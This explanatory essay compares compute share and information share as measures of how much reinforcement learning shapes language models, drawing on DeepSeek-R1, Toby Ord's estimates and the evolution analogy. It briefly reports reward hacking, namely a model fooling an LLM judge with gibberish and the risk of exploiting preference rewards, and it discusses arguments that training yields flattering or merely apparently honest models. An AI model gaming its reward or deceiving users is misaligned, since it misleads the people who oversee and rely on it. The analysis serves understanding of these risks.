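# Compute share and information share as measures of reinforcement learning's influence on AI models

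## How models are trained and why the evolution analogy enters

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. RL began as a small finishing step, but a developer can now use as much computation for it as for pretraining. Even then, the scores may carry less than a ten-thousandth of the information in the pretraining text. RL's influence on such a model is therefore about half of the total if measured by computation, but may be next to nothing if measured by information.

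The choice between these answers affects a long-running dispute in AI safety. Some writers compare training to natural selection, which produced humans who do not particularly want to spread their genes, and they expect trained AI systems to diverge from their developers' aims in a similar way. A common reply is that training gives a model far richer feedback than natural selection gave animals, which is plainly true of pretraining but much less clearly true of RL.

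### From base model to reinforcement learning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining as a run of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model is essentially a list of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure, called gradient descent, compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, calculates which small change to each weight would have made that token more probable, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues any text it is given but does not yet behave like an assistant.

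The later stage, called post-training, includes several techniques. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works like pretraining but uses example answers instead of general text, so the model still gets a correction on every token. In RL, the model writes its own answer instead of learning from an example, and the whole answer gets a scalar reward, a single number that is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. One such attempt, from the prompt to the final score, is called an episode or rollout. The score may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists RL with automatic checks separately, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

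### One update, on one maths problem

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets the correct answer three times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI's account of how it trained a reasoning model, gives a rule for updating the model after these attempts. The rule is a policy-gradient method, which means it raises or lowers the probability of every token in an episode according to the episode's reward.

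Three attempts score 1 and five score 0, so the average is 0.375. The procedure subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread, which is about 0.48 here. This gives each correct attempt a weight of about +1.29 and each wrong one a weight of about −0.77. The procedure then calculates which change to the model would make each attempt more probable. It moves the model in that direction for the three correct attempts and in the opposite direction, less strongly, for the five wrong ones. Afterwards, the model should be somewhat more likely to write each of the correct solutions when given the same problem, and somewhat less likely to write each of the wrong ones.

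The positive and negative weights balance because three times 1.29 equals five times 0.77, up to rounding. If all eight attempts open with the same line, the pushes on that line therefore cancel. A step that occurs in all three successes and only one failure gets a strong push upwards. The method can thus pick out useful steps without anyone marking them, but only by comparing attempts, because every step within a single attempt gets the same weight. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

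In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that the update reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including any wrong steps the model may have taken before it reached the right answer. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a minute of work yields only one number, which the procedure spreads over every token of the work.

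Scoring each step of a solution, rather than only the final answer, requires a judge. Karpathy explained that when the judge is another language model, the model in training soon finds ways to fool it. In one case, the solutions trailed off into "dhdhdhdh" and the judge gave them full marks. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned judges for its reasoning tasks because of the same concern. Checking only the final answer is crude, but it is much harder to cheat.

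This method is crude, but it works. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek-AI trained by RL alone, made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per update, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. Two restraints kept the updates modest. One limited how much a single update could gain by changing an attempt's probability. The other was a small penalty on KL divergence, which here measured how far the model's probability distribution had moved from that of a periodically refreshed reference copy. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rewards covered only the correctness of the answer and the format of the response, yet the model began to write much longer responses and check its own work. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly jumped.

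### Operations and bits

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that a training run performs. RL's compute share is the fraction of a model's total training FLOPs used in the RL stage. It doesn't measure what that computation achieved.

A bit is the amount of information gained from learning the result of a fair coin toss. The result of tossing a two-headed coin provides no information because it is known beforehand, while a result expected with a probability of one in eight provides three bits, as much as three fair tosses. Both stages of training can be measured this way. In pretraining, the next token provides more bits the less the model expected it. In RL, a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit on average, and it reaches that maximum when the model succeeds half the time. RL's information share is its fraction of all the bits that the training signals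 could provide.

The eight attempts show how much the two counts can differ. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an episode of long reasoning and assumes that a token supplies about three bits through most of pretraining. On those figures, the model writes 80,000 tokens and receives at most eight bits, whereas 80,000 tokens of pretraining text could have supplied about 240,000. Ord treats the computation per token as the same in both cases, so pretraining could supply 30,000 times as much information for the same computation. He notes that these figures are upper limits and that some bits are worth far more than others.

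### The analogy with natural selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare AI training to evolution in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), "You Don't Get What You Train For". They argue that natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, and that it acted on outward results. Ancestors who enjoyed sugar found energy-rich food and left more descendants, who inherited the enjoyment of sugar but no concern for calories or genes. This difference had no visible effect while sweet foods were also nourishing. Then people acquired technology and invented sucralose. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes it as satisfying the taste for sugar while supplying no energy. Soares made the same point with Oreos and Doritos on the Clearer Thinking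 podcast.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter, uses the example of a squirrel to explain why natural selection did not simply instil the goal of reproducing. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to reproduce would need to understand winter, hunger and mating, and how they are related. Its ancestors had to survive winter long before any of them had a brain capable of that. A compulsion to hide nuts was far easier for selection to produce, and it worked. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that gradient descent likewise favours whatever inner mechanism most easily produces better behaviour now.

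The critical *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the passage in which the book applies the argument to AI. In the book's example, a model is trained to be a helpful assistant, and training happens to produce machinery that steers it towards, say, cheerful responses from users. During training, the users who respond cheerfully are mostly the ones the model has served well. A much more capable system with that machinery would seek out things it prefers even to cheerful users, and nobody can say in advance what those would be. The book regards the flattery of present-day chatbots as an early instance. It adds that the training data cannot settle whether a model is truly helpful or merely gets people to call it helpful, since both kinds of model would fit the data equally well.

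### The reply from rich feedback, and where RL leaves it

Zack M. Davis sets out the common reply to the evolution analogy in *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia argues that human desires are odd because evolution's reward was sparse. Selection depended only on which genes spread, so accidents of the ancestral environment settled the rest. A developer can supply as much supervision as the task needs, and a model that must match billions of expected outputs has much less room for strange drives. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, adds that evolution acted indirectly, on a genome that set up a learning brain, while developers train the whole system directly. Developers can also penalise bad behaviour when they see it, whereas selection could not act against a craving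 for ice cream before ice cream existed.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, written in August 2025, estimates that selection among human ancestors could fix only a handful of bits per generation, all of which had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent computes an adjustment for every one of billions of parameters on every batch of text. They do not find this difference reassuring, because it gives gradient descent room for a complete guide to lying. They think people are sometimes thoroughly honest partly because the genome lacked that room, and real honesty was a compact way to appear honest. If they are right, rich feedback gives close control over what a model does in training without giving the same control over why it does it.

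Still, the argument from rich feedback has force against the claim that training is as blind as natural selection, at least for pretraining. An animal's life yields one crude result, the number of its surviving offspring, while a page of text yields hundreds of separate corrections. When Simplicia makes this case in Davis's dialogue, Doomimir replies that the developers then went on to apply reinforcement learning. An episode of RL does look rather like a life. The model does thousands of things, receives one number at the end, and whatever accompanied success becomes more common, whether or not it helped.

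RL resembles evolution only in part. Natural selection depends on useful mutations arising at random, whereas the policy gradient computes how to change each weight to make a successful attempt more probable. This feedback is directed but not rich, because it doesn't show which parts of the attempt contributed to its success. RL also starts from a pretrained model that can already write a passable solution, and the developer chooses the tasks and the scoring, while no one sets the criteria for natural selection.

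Much of the later argument depends on Simplicia's answer to the retort. She says that if "most of the bits of search are coming from pretraining", then a little RL for steering is not dangerous in the way it would be if the model's core abilities came out of RL. In 2024, one could accept that there was only a little RL without asking how it was measured. The measure now matters because RL is still a very small part of training by bits, but not necessarily by compute.

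### What "influence" could mean

Simplicia's sentence also assumes that the stage that supplied the bits is the stage that shaped the model, but this is only one sense of influence. RL's influence on a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, can be understood in at least three senses: how much RL changed the model, where the content of the disposition came from, and what the model would have been like without RL.

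The three standards can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a base model, prompted to act as an adviser, reads a weak business plan. It gives a candid verdict in half its attempts and flatters in the other half. Users reward the flattery, and after RL the model flatters nearly every time. RL has at most doubled the probability of each flattering answer, a change of at most one bit of KL divergence. The compliments, the tone and the ability to guess what an ambitious person hopes to hear all came from pretraining. RL therefore contributed almost nothing by the size of the change or the source of the content, but without it the model would have had no consistent tendency to flatter.

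Conversely, a long course of RL on mathematics might greatly change a model's weights and written reasoning without changing how it interacts with people. The content does not always come from pretraining either. Despite his complaints about RL, Karpathy told Patel that it can lead a model to solutions that humans might never have come up with.

The third sense is closest to what people worry about when they ask whether RL makes models deceptive or hungry for approval. It is also the hardest to define, because the answer depends on which model without RL is used for comparison. Karpathy recalled how surprising it was that fine-tuning a base model on text that looked like conversations very quickly turned it into an assistant, with its knowledge intact. The difference due to RL could therefore be much smaller when measured against a fine-tuned model of this kind than against the base model,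 where RL may seem to have created the assistant's whole character. Finding out requires training the fine-tuned model without RL and comparing the two, because the FLOPs and bits of a single training run don't measure that difference.

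## Compute share: how much training goes to reinforcement learning

FLOPs are the easier of the two quantities to count. The amount of arithmetic in a training run depends almost entirely on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes, so anyone who knows both can estimate the total without access to the computers. However, developers seldom publish both numbers for RL, and it isn't always clear which computation counts as RL.

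### The counting rule

A model uses each of its parameters about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N FLOPs per token when it processes or generates text without training. Training on the token takes about 4N more FLOPs, because gradient descent works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. Pretraining on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOPs. For models that use only part of the network for each token, N counts only the active parameters, meaning those used for that token.

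RL takes more compute per token because the model has to generate its own training material. Generating an episode takes about 2N FLOPs per token and learning from it takes the usual 6N, for a total of 8N. The total rises to 10N if the developer also runs each episode through a reference copy of the model to calculate the penalty on KL divergence, as *DeepSeek-R1* describes. An older method, PPO, also trains a second network to predict the reward from a partial answer. That network is usually about as large as the model, so it can nearly double the compute. DeepSeek-AI avoided the need for a second network by comparing attempts at the same problem with one another.

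A token of RL therefore takes only about 1.3 to 1.7 times as many FLOPs as a token of pretraining. RL's share of training compute depends mostly on how many tokens the model generates.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated relatively few tokens. Its base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token, and DeepSeek-AI pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The RL run comprised 5.3 million episodes. DeepSeek-AI shows their average length only as a curve, which rises during training, so the first two rows below use assumed averages of 5,000 and 8,000 tokens over the whole run. The last row gives an upper bound, calculated as if every episode ran to the maximum length allowed, which was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 of the 10,400 updates and 65,536 after that.

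| Assumed length and cost per token | Tokens written | RL FLOPs | Ratio to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens, 8N | 27 billion | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 0.24% |
| 8,000 tokens, 10N | 43 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.48% |
| Maximum length, 10N | 211 billion | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.4% |

A footnote in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article by the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, gives a much higher figure, putting R1-Zero's RL compute at one-fifth of its pretraining compute after 8,000 updates. If that is a ratio of FLOPs, it is hard to reconcile with the published settings. The rule omits part of the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Including it could raise the ceiling a few times over, but not to one-fifth.

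### What developers have disclosed

RL compute has grown a great deal since then, but developers tend to announce multiples rather than totals. When OpenAI launched its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart in which o3's RL compute was ten times that of its predecessor, o1. RL's share of training compute can't be worked out from that multiple alone, and the two estimates given here are by outsiders. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, illustrates the increase with a rise from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, and reports a widespread belief that o3's RL still used far less than the roughly 10²⁵ FLOPs of pretraining. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives a much higher guess of about as much as GPT-4's pretraining, but it measures GPU time (the hours the chips were busy) and accounts for RL's less efficient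 use of the chips.

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a slide suggesting that the model's RL had used as much compute as its pretraining, though it was unclear whether the bars on the slide represented operations or GPU time. According to The Information, xAI also said that Grok 4 had received ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million, but the estimate relies largely on vague statements from xAI and does not separate pretraining from RL.

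Later in 2025, DeepSeek-AI gave a firmer number in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. This budget covers supervised fine-tuning as well as RL, so RL's part is smaller. The percentage is also relative to pretraining rather than to the total. Spending 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining makes post-training about 9% of the total, and spending equally on both makes it 50%. Even so, the contrast with R1-Zero is large for one company within a year.

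For other models, there are only analysts' estimates. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put post-training at around 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably below 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. They believe Google increased this share for Gemini 3 but still lagged behind other leading developers. Ord, writing in November 2025, thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to parity with pretraining compute but had not quite reached it. The two views are hard to reconcile, at least for Google, and neither comes with a calculation that could decide between them.

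How fast RL's share is growing is less controversial. Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 article that compute for reasoning training, which is mostly RL, was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, RL compute would grow from half a percent of a fixed pretraining budget to equal it in seven to twelve months. Growth could not continue at that rate for much longer, because each further tenfold increase in RL would multiply the total cost of training.

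In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on its own compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measures of progress. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute in one week of July, and research led by AI systems used about 12%. RL's share can't be calculated from these figures because they divide compute by the purpose of the work, and RL and pretraining can each serve either purpose.

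### Operations, chip time and money

The unit matters because RL uses chips inefficiently. In pretraining, a chip can process all the tokens of a text at once, but in RL the model has to generate tokens one at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. A few very long episodes can also hold up a batch, and running a program to check whether it works takes time without adding to the model's FLOP count. DeepSeek-AI scheduled these checks to overlap with the generation of other episodes to reduce waiting.

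Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, show how to convert FLOPs into chip-hours and dollars. They multiply the number of FLOPs a chip could perform in an hour at full speed by its utilisation, the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Dividing a run's FLOPs by the result gives chip-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly rental price gives dollars. They assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining. For RL, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix.

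If the bars on xAI's slide stood for equal GPU time, RL's share of Grok 4's FLOPs would have been about 30% using the midpoints (on a logarithmic scale) of the ranges in the main text, and about 12% using those in the appendix. The same uncertainty affects the conversion from FLOPs to chip time for R1-Zero. RL that used half a percent of pretraining's FLOPs could have taken about 1% to 3.5% as much chip time. FLOPs are better for comparing the amount of arithmetic in each stage, but chip time and dollars come closer to measuring what a developer had to give up to do the RL.

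### Which computation belongs to RL

Compute share counts failed attempts in full. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and the developer samples 16, all 16 will fail about 85% of the time. The model learns nothing from such a group, but generating it takes as much compute as generating a useful one. DeepSeek-V3.2's training also left some failed episodes out of the update when the model had changed too much since generating them. RL compute therefore includes a lot of searching that changes no weights, and probably more of it when the tasks are harder.

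It is also unclear how to divide the compute used to pretrain a base model among several models built on it. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, though the Alignment Forum essay gives GPT-4.1 as the more likely base for o3. Imagine a base that took 100 units of compute to pretrain and three models made from it with 10, 30 and 60 units of RL. Counting all 100 units toward each model gives RL shares of 9%, 23% and 38%, but the developer has used as much compute for RL as for pretraining overall. Both ways of counting are valid. The per-model share describes how one model was made, which is what matters for that model's dispositions, and the overall share describes how the developer used its compute.

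The stages of training are also becoming harder to separate. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-AI first used large amounts of RL to train separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then used supervised fine-tuning to train the final model on examples the specialists generated, which brought it almost to their level, before giving it further training with RL. Counting only the final model's RL would leave out the runs that gave the specialists those skills.

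Text from RL-trained models also enters earlier stages of training. Kourabi and Patel report that developers reuse records of past RL episodes in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. DeepSeek-AI found answers written by OpenAI's models on some of the web pages it used to pretrain the base model of R1-Zero. So a model can pick up habits that RL produced in another model before any of its own training compute has gone to RL.

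Some compute falls outside both stages. Epoch AI's 2025 article lists three uses: training reward models that score episodes, generating synthetic text with other models, and training a large "teacher" whose outputs a smaller model learns to copy. Generating synthetic text can take substantial compute. In the extreme case of Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as pretraining.

Most of what AI companies spend on research goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. A company could therefore devote most of its research to RL and still release a model with a small RL compute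 share.

### The best split in a small world

Finding out how much of a compute budget RL should receive takes experiments, and running them on large language models would mean training those models many times at enormous cost. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. Each model then learned from examples to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, it practised chess puzzles by RL, scoring 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. For four model sizes, the team started RL from versions with different amounts of pretraining, so they could compare different ways of dividing the same total compute.

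Away from the extremes of very easy and very hard puzzles, a simple law fitted the results:

score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

C is the compute spent on RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOPs. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The function f gives the score a model reaches with the reference amount of RL, which is higher when the loss is lower. The slope g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it grew with the number of pretraining tokens. Better pretraining therefore raised both the score after a given amount of RL and the gain from each further tenfold increase.

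The score rises with the logarithm of RL compute, which explains why neither pretraining nor RL should take the whole budget. For a given pretrained model, raising RL from 1% to 10% of some compute budget adds as much to the score as raising it from 10% to 100%, but takes a tenth as much additional compute. Pretraining also has diminishing returns, so a larger budget leaves more room for RL.

Shen and colleagues combined their law with a standard formula for pretraining loss. Without training the models, they calculated the best of 400 splits of compute between pretraining and RL at each of 260 budgets. The best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and rose to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. In actual training runs with a 20-million-parameter model, the RL share that gave the best results rose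 from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

The answer also depends on what counts as success. These percentages are for a model that gets one attempt at each puzzle. When success meant solving a puzzle in at least one of 16 attempts, RL did little for the larger models and occasionally made them slightly worse, and using the compute for more pretraining often worked better.

The direction of the trend is more believable than the percentages. The largest budget in the calculation, 10²¹ FLOPs, is about a three-thousandth of the compute DeepSeek-AI used to pretrain R1-Zero's base model. Chess has exact answers, and the models needed only 81 different tokens. The straight line in the law also approximates the middle of an S-shaped curve, so it must become inaccurate as scores approach their ceiling. Shen and colleagues warn against using the numbers to predict the behaviour of language models. They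 repeated part of the study with a language model of 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text, and pretraining again predicted both the score after RL and the rate of improvement, but they did not look for the best split in that experiment.

### What a tenfold increase buys

Ord's evidence comes from much larger models. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering. Over a roughly 100-fold increase in compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL. Since the RL line was half as steep, Ord concludes that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this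 estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across the two models.

This evidence comes from only one company's charts and one competition. Ord finds indirect support in other tests, where o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance, as one would expect if ten times more RL improves performance as much as three times more inference. The comparison also treats RL and inference as alternatives, although Ord points out that much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching a model to make good use of long reasoning, so the extra inference would have improved performance less without RL.

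How much a tenfold increase in RL compute adds to the total cost of training depends on where RL starts. In Ord's example, going from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises the total by about 9%, while a tenfold increase from parity with pretraining multiplies it by 5.5. In November 2025 Ord therefore expected cheap gains from RL to end after another jump or two. That forecast assumes the slope stays the same, but better RL methods could make it steeper.

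### Effort, priority and effect

If each tenfold increase in RL compute yields roughly the same gain, then compute share is a poor guide to how much RL has improved a model. A rise from 0.1% to 1% of pretraining compute should improve performance about as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, but the first barely changes RL's share of the total, while the second takes it from 9% to half. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME came from RL that probably used less than half a percent as much compute as pretraining. According to Epoch AI's 2025 article, o1's reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as its pretraining. With that training and more time to think, o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI judges that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

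Compute share shows where a developer has put its resources. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic tracks compute allocation partly because it reveals where developers focus their efforts and how that changes. Compute is also among the easiest inputs to verify. A rising RL share is good evidence that a developer expects RL to produce good results. It also adds information missing from pretraining loss, which does not depend on RL at all, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

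For a model's dispositions, the purpose of RL may matter more than the amount. The finished DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, went through a last RL stage of 1,700 updates, and DeepSeek-AI used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400. Over the whole stage, the model's accuracy on AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, since earlier RL had already trained its reasoning. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a rival's, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. DeepSeek-AI kept the preference training short because it found that with more updates the model might learn to exploit the reward. The last stage was itself a small part of training, so the RL that bears most directly on how a model treats its users can make up very little of the total.

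## Information share: how many bits a reward can deliver

Doubling the length of every episode roughly doubles the compute that an RL run uses, but the model still receives only one score per episode. Measuring a run in bits therefore gives a very different result from measuring it in FLOPs. Before the present RL boom, *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) used information theory to work out what an RL agent should try to learn and remember.

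### From one score to a whole run

A result of probability q provides log₂(1/q) bits. Take a problem that the model solves in 1% of its attempts. A success provides 6.64 bits, but it is rare. A failure is common but provides only 0.0145 bits, because it was almost certain anyway. Over many attempts, the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per score. For any pass rate p, the same calculation gives

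H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This average is the entropy of the score. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5, falls slowly at first as p moves away from 0.5, and reaches zero when success is impossible or certain. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, calculate that in groups of eight attempts the entropy is 1 bit per attempt when four succeed, 0.81 when two do, and 0.54 when one does.

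A one-bit reward can direct an update to billions of weights because the attempt determines how the weights would move relative to one another, and the score determines only whether they move that way or the opposite way. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that proves the bound for a simplified task, uses the data-processing inequality to explain why such a large update can still carry only one bit of new information. This standard theorem says that no calculation can produce more information about something than its inputs contained. The inputs here are the attempt and its score. The model wrote the attempt before anyone checked it, so the attempt contains nothing about the correct answer that the model didn't already have, and only the score adds anything new.

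The proof assumes that the model wrote everything in the attempt, so it doesn't cover error messages, search results or other outside text. One objection to counting only the reward is based on this outside text.

Over a whole run, the scores from n episodes with pass rates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ provide at most H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(pₙ) bits in total, which can't exceed n. They provide less if some scores make others predictable. Suppose eight attempts at a maths problem end in only three different answers. Attempts with the same answer must get the same score, so only four patterns of scores are possible: one for each answer being correct, and one for all three being wrong. The eight scores therefore provide at most two bits instead of eight. More generally, *sft v rl* shows that M different answers allow at most log₂(M + 1) bits.

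One bit per episode is therefore a generous figure for R1-Zero, which made 16 attempts at each problem. If all its tasks had been maths problems with a single correct answer, each group of 16 attempts could have provided at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, and all 332,800 groups about 1.4 million bits. This limit doesn't apply to programming tasks, since many different programs can pass the same tests.

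According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's reward was the sum of equally weighted scores for correctness and format. If each score was 0 or 1, the reward had three possible values rather than the two of a pass-or-fail reward, which raises the ceiling to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per episode. But once a model has learned the format, the format score is predictable and adds almost no information.

### Why unanimous groups teach nothing

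Some of the information in the scores never reaches the weights. For example, when all eight attempts at a very hard problem fail, the scores provide a little information, namely that those eight solutions are wrong, but the group comparison discards it.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) states as a theorem that the gradient is zero if all the attempts at a problem get the same score. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a more general version, in which the size of the update can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the scores within the group of attempts. This limit is about two-thirds as high for a group with one success in eight attempts as for a group split evenly between successes and failures.

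*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small mathematics model attempted each problem in a standard collection 512 times. The model was then trained only on 190 problems that it had either always solved or always failed. During this training, the reward signal vanished, leaving mainly the penalty on KL divergence.

The chance that a group of N attempts at a pass rate of p contains both successes and failures is 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight attempts, the chance is 99% at a pass rate of one in two, 66% at one in eight, and less than 8% at one in a hundred. On hard problems, each score is less informative on average, and most groups also contribute nothing to the update.

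This loss is large in practice. In one of the mathematics runs by Zhu and colleagues, 51.3% of ordinary groups were unanimous, even though the researchers had left out problems the model already solved at least three-quarters of the time. They tried to move the pass rate towards a half by changing where attempts began. On a problem the model mostly failed, they had it continue from the first part of a successful attempt. On a problem it mostly solved, it had to recover from the start of a failed attempt.

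Only 26.8% of these restarted groups were unanimous. Across four models, training reached about the same performance as the ordinary method 1.2 to 2 times as fast. The restarts also made the model practise completing solutions it seldom found and repairing mistakes it seldom made, so better-balanced scores can't explain all of the speed-up. Still, a version that used only the hard problems gained much less than the full method, as one would expect if balance mattered for both hard and easy problems.

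### Three bits per token, one bit per episode

Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought this kind of counting to a wider audience. He reaches his figure of three bits per token for pretraining by lowering an estimate of how much a model could learn from each token. GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, and identifying one takes about 16 bits without any knowledge of the text. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Most tokens are fairly predictable to a model that has also learned to use the preceding text, so about three bits per token remain for most of pretraining.

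As a check, Ord compares the size of GPT-4 with its training data. He assumes that the model has a trillion parameters, which can hold about 30 trillion bits, and that it was trained on 10 trillion tokens. That gives three bits of storage per token. The match surprised him. He guesses that the model learns less than the text contains and stores it less compactly than it could, and that the two inefficiencies roughly cancel. The check shows only that GPT-4 would have had room for three bits per token, not that it learned that many.

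In RL, the information per token depends on the length of the episode. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a typical AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord's figure of 10,000 tokens per episode is based on lengths like these, and it gives less than 0.0001 bits per token.

Longer tasks provide far fewer bits per token written. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read. Ord guesses that o3 wrote a million of them. With that allowance, o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. An RL run on such tasks would provide less than one bit per million tokens written, about a three-millionth of Ord's figure for pretraining.

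The million-token figure is the weaker estimate because it is a guess about a test, not a record of actual training. Developers also train on tasks of many lengths, and short ones provide more bits for the same compute. But even the estimate for 10,000 tokens leaves a gap of 30,000 to one.

As Ord acknowledges, a stage with a higher limit doesn't necessarily teach more. Some of the information in pretraining text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas success or failure at a task is almost always relevant to that task. Ord concedes that this leaves "room for these information-theoretic arguments to carry a lot less weight".

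He still doubts that a gap of this size could be harmless. GPT-4 would have to contain less than one bit of real information per 100,000 parameters to have learned less per token from pretraining than a million-token episode of RL allows. This is a strong argument about how much a model learns, but it doesn't address whether the small amount learned from RL might matter more.

### Depth without breadth?

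Ord has to explain how RL has achieved so much with so few bits. His best guess is that it trades breadth for depth. RL can take a model far beyond human ability on a narrow task, but unlike pretraining, it doesn't improve thousands of other skills at the same time.

Ord's main examples are the game-playing systems that Google DeepMind built before the era of language models. The company hoped that its Atari agent could use what it learned in one game to play another, but training on one usually interfered with the other. Its Go program was superhuman at Go but couldn't have played noughts and crosses. By contrast, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that their developers didn't know about until the public tried them. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL takes up more of training. If he is right, a high score on a test that a developer trained for is weaker evidence of the model's other abilities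 than it used to be.

The bit count is compatible with this hypothesis but does little to establish it. A shortage of bits limits how many separate things a model can learn from RL, but not how widely each one applies. For example, a slightly stronger habit of checking its work may take few bits to specify and could help in almost any subject. The game-playing agents are also a poor comparison, because RL had to teach them everything, while a language model starts RL with broad knowledge that it only needs to use better.

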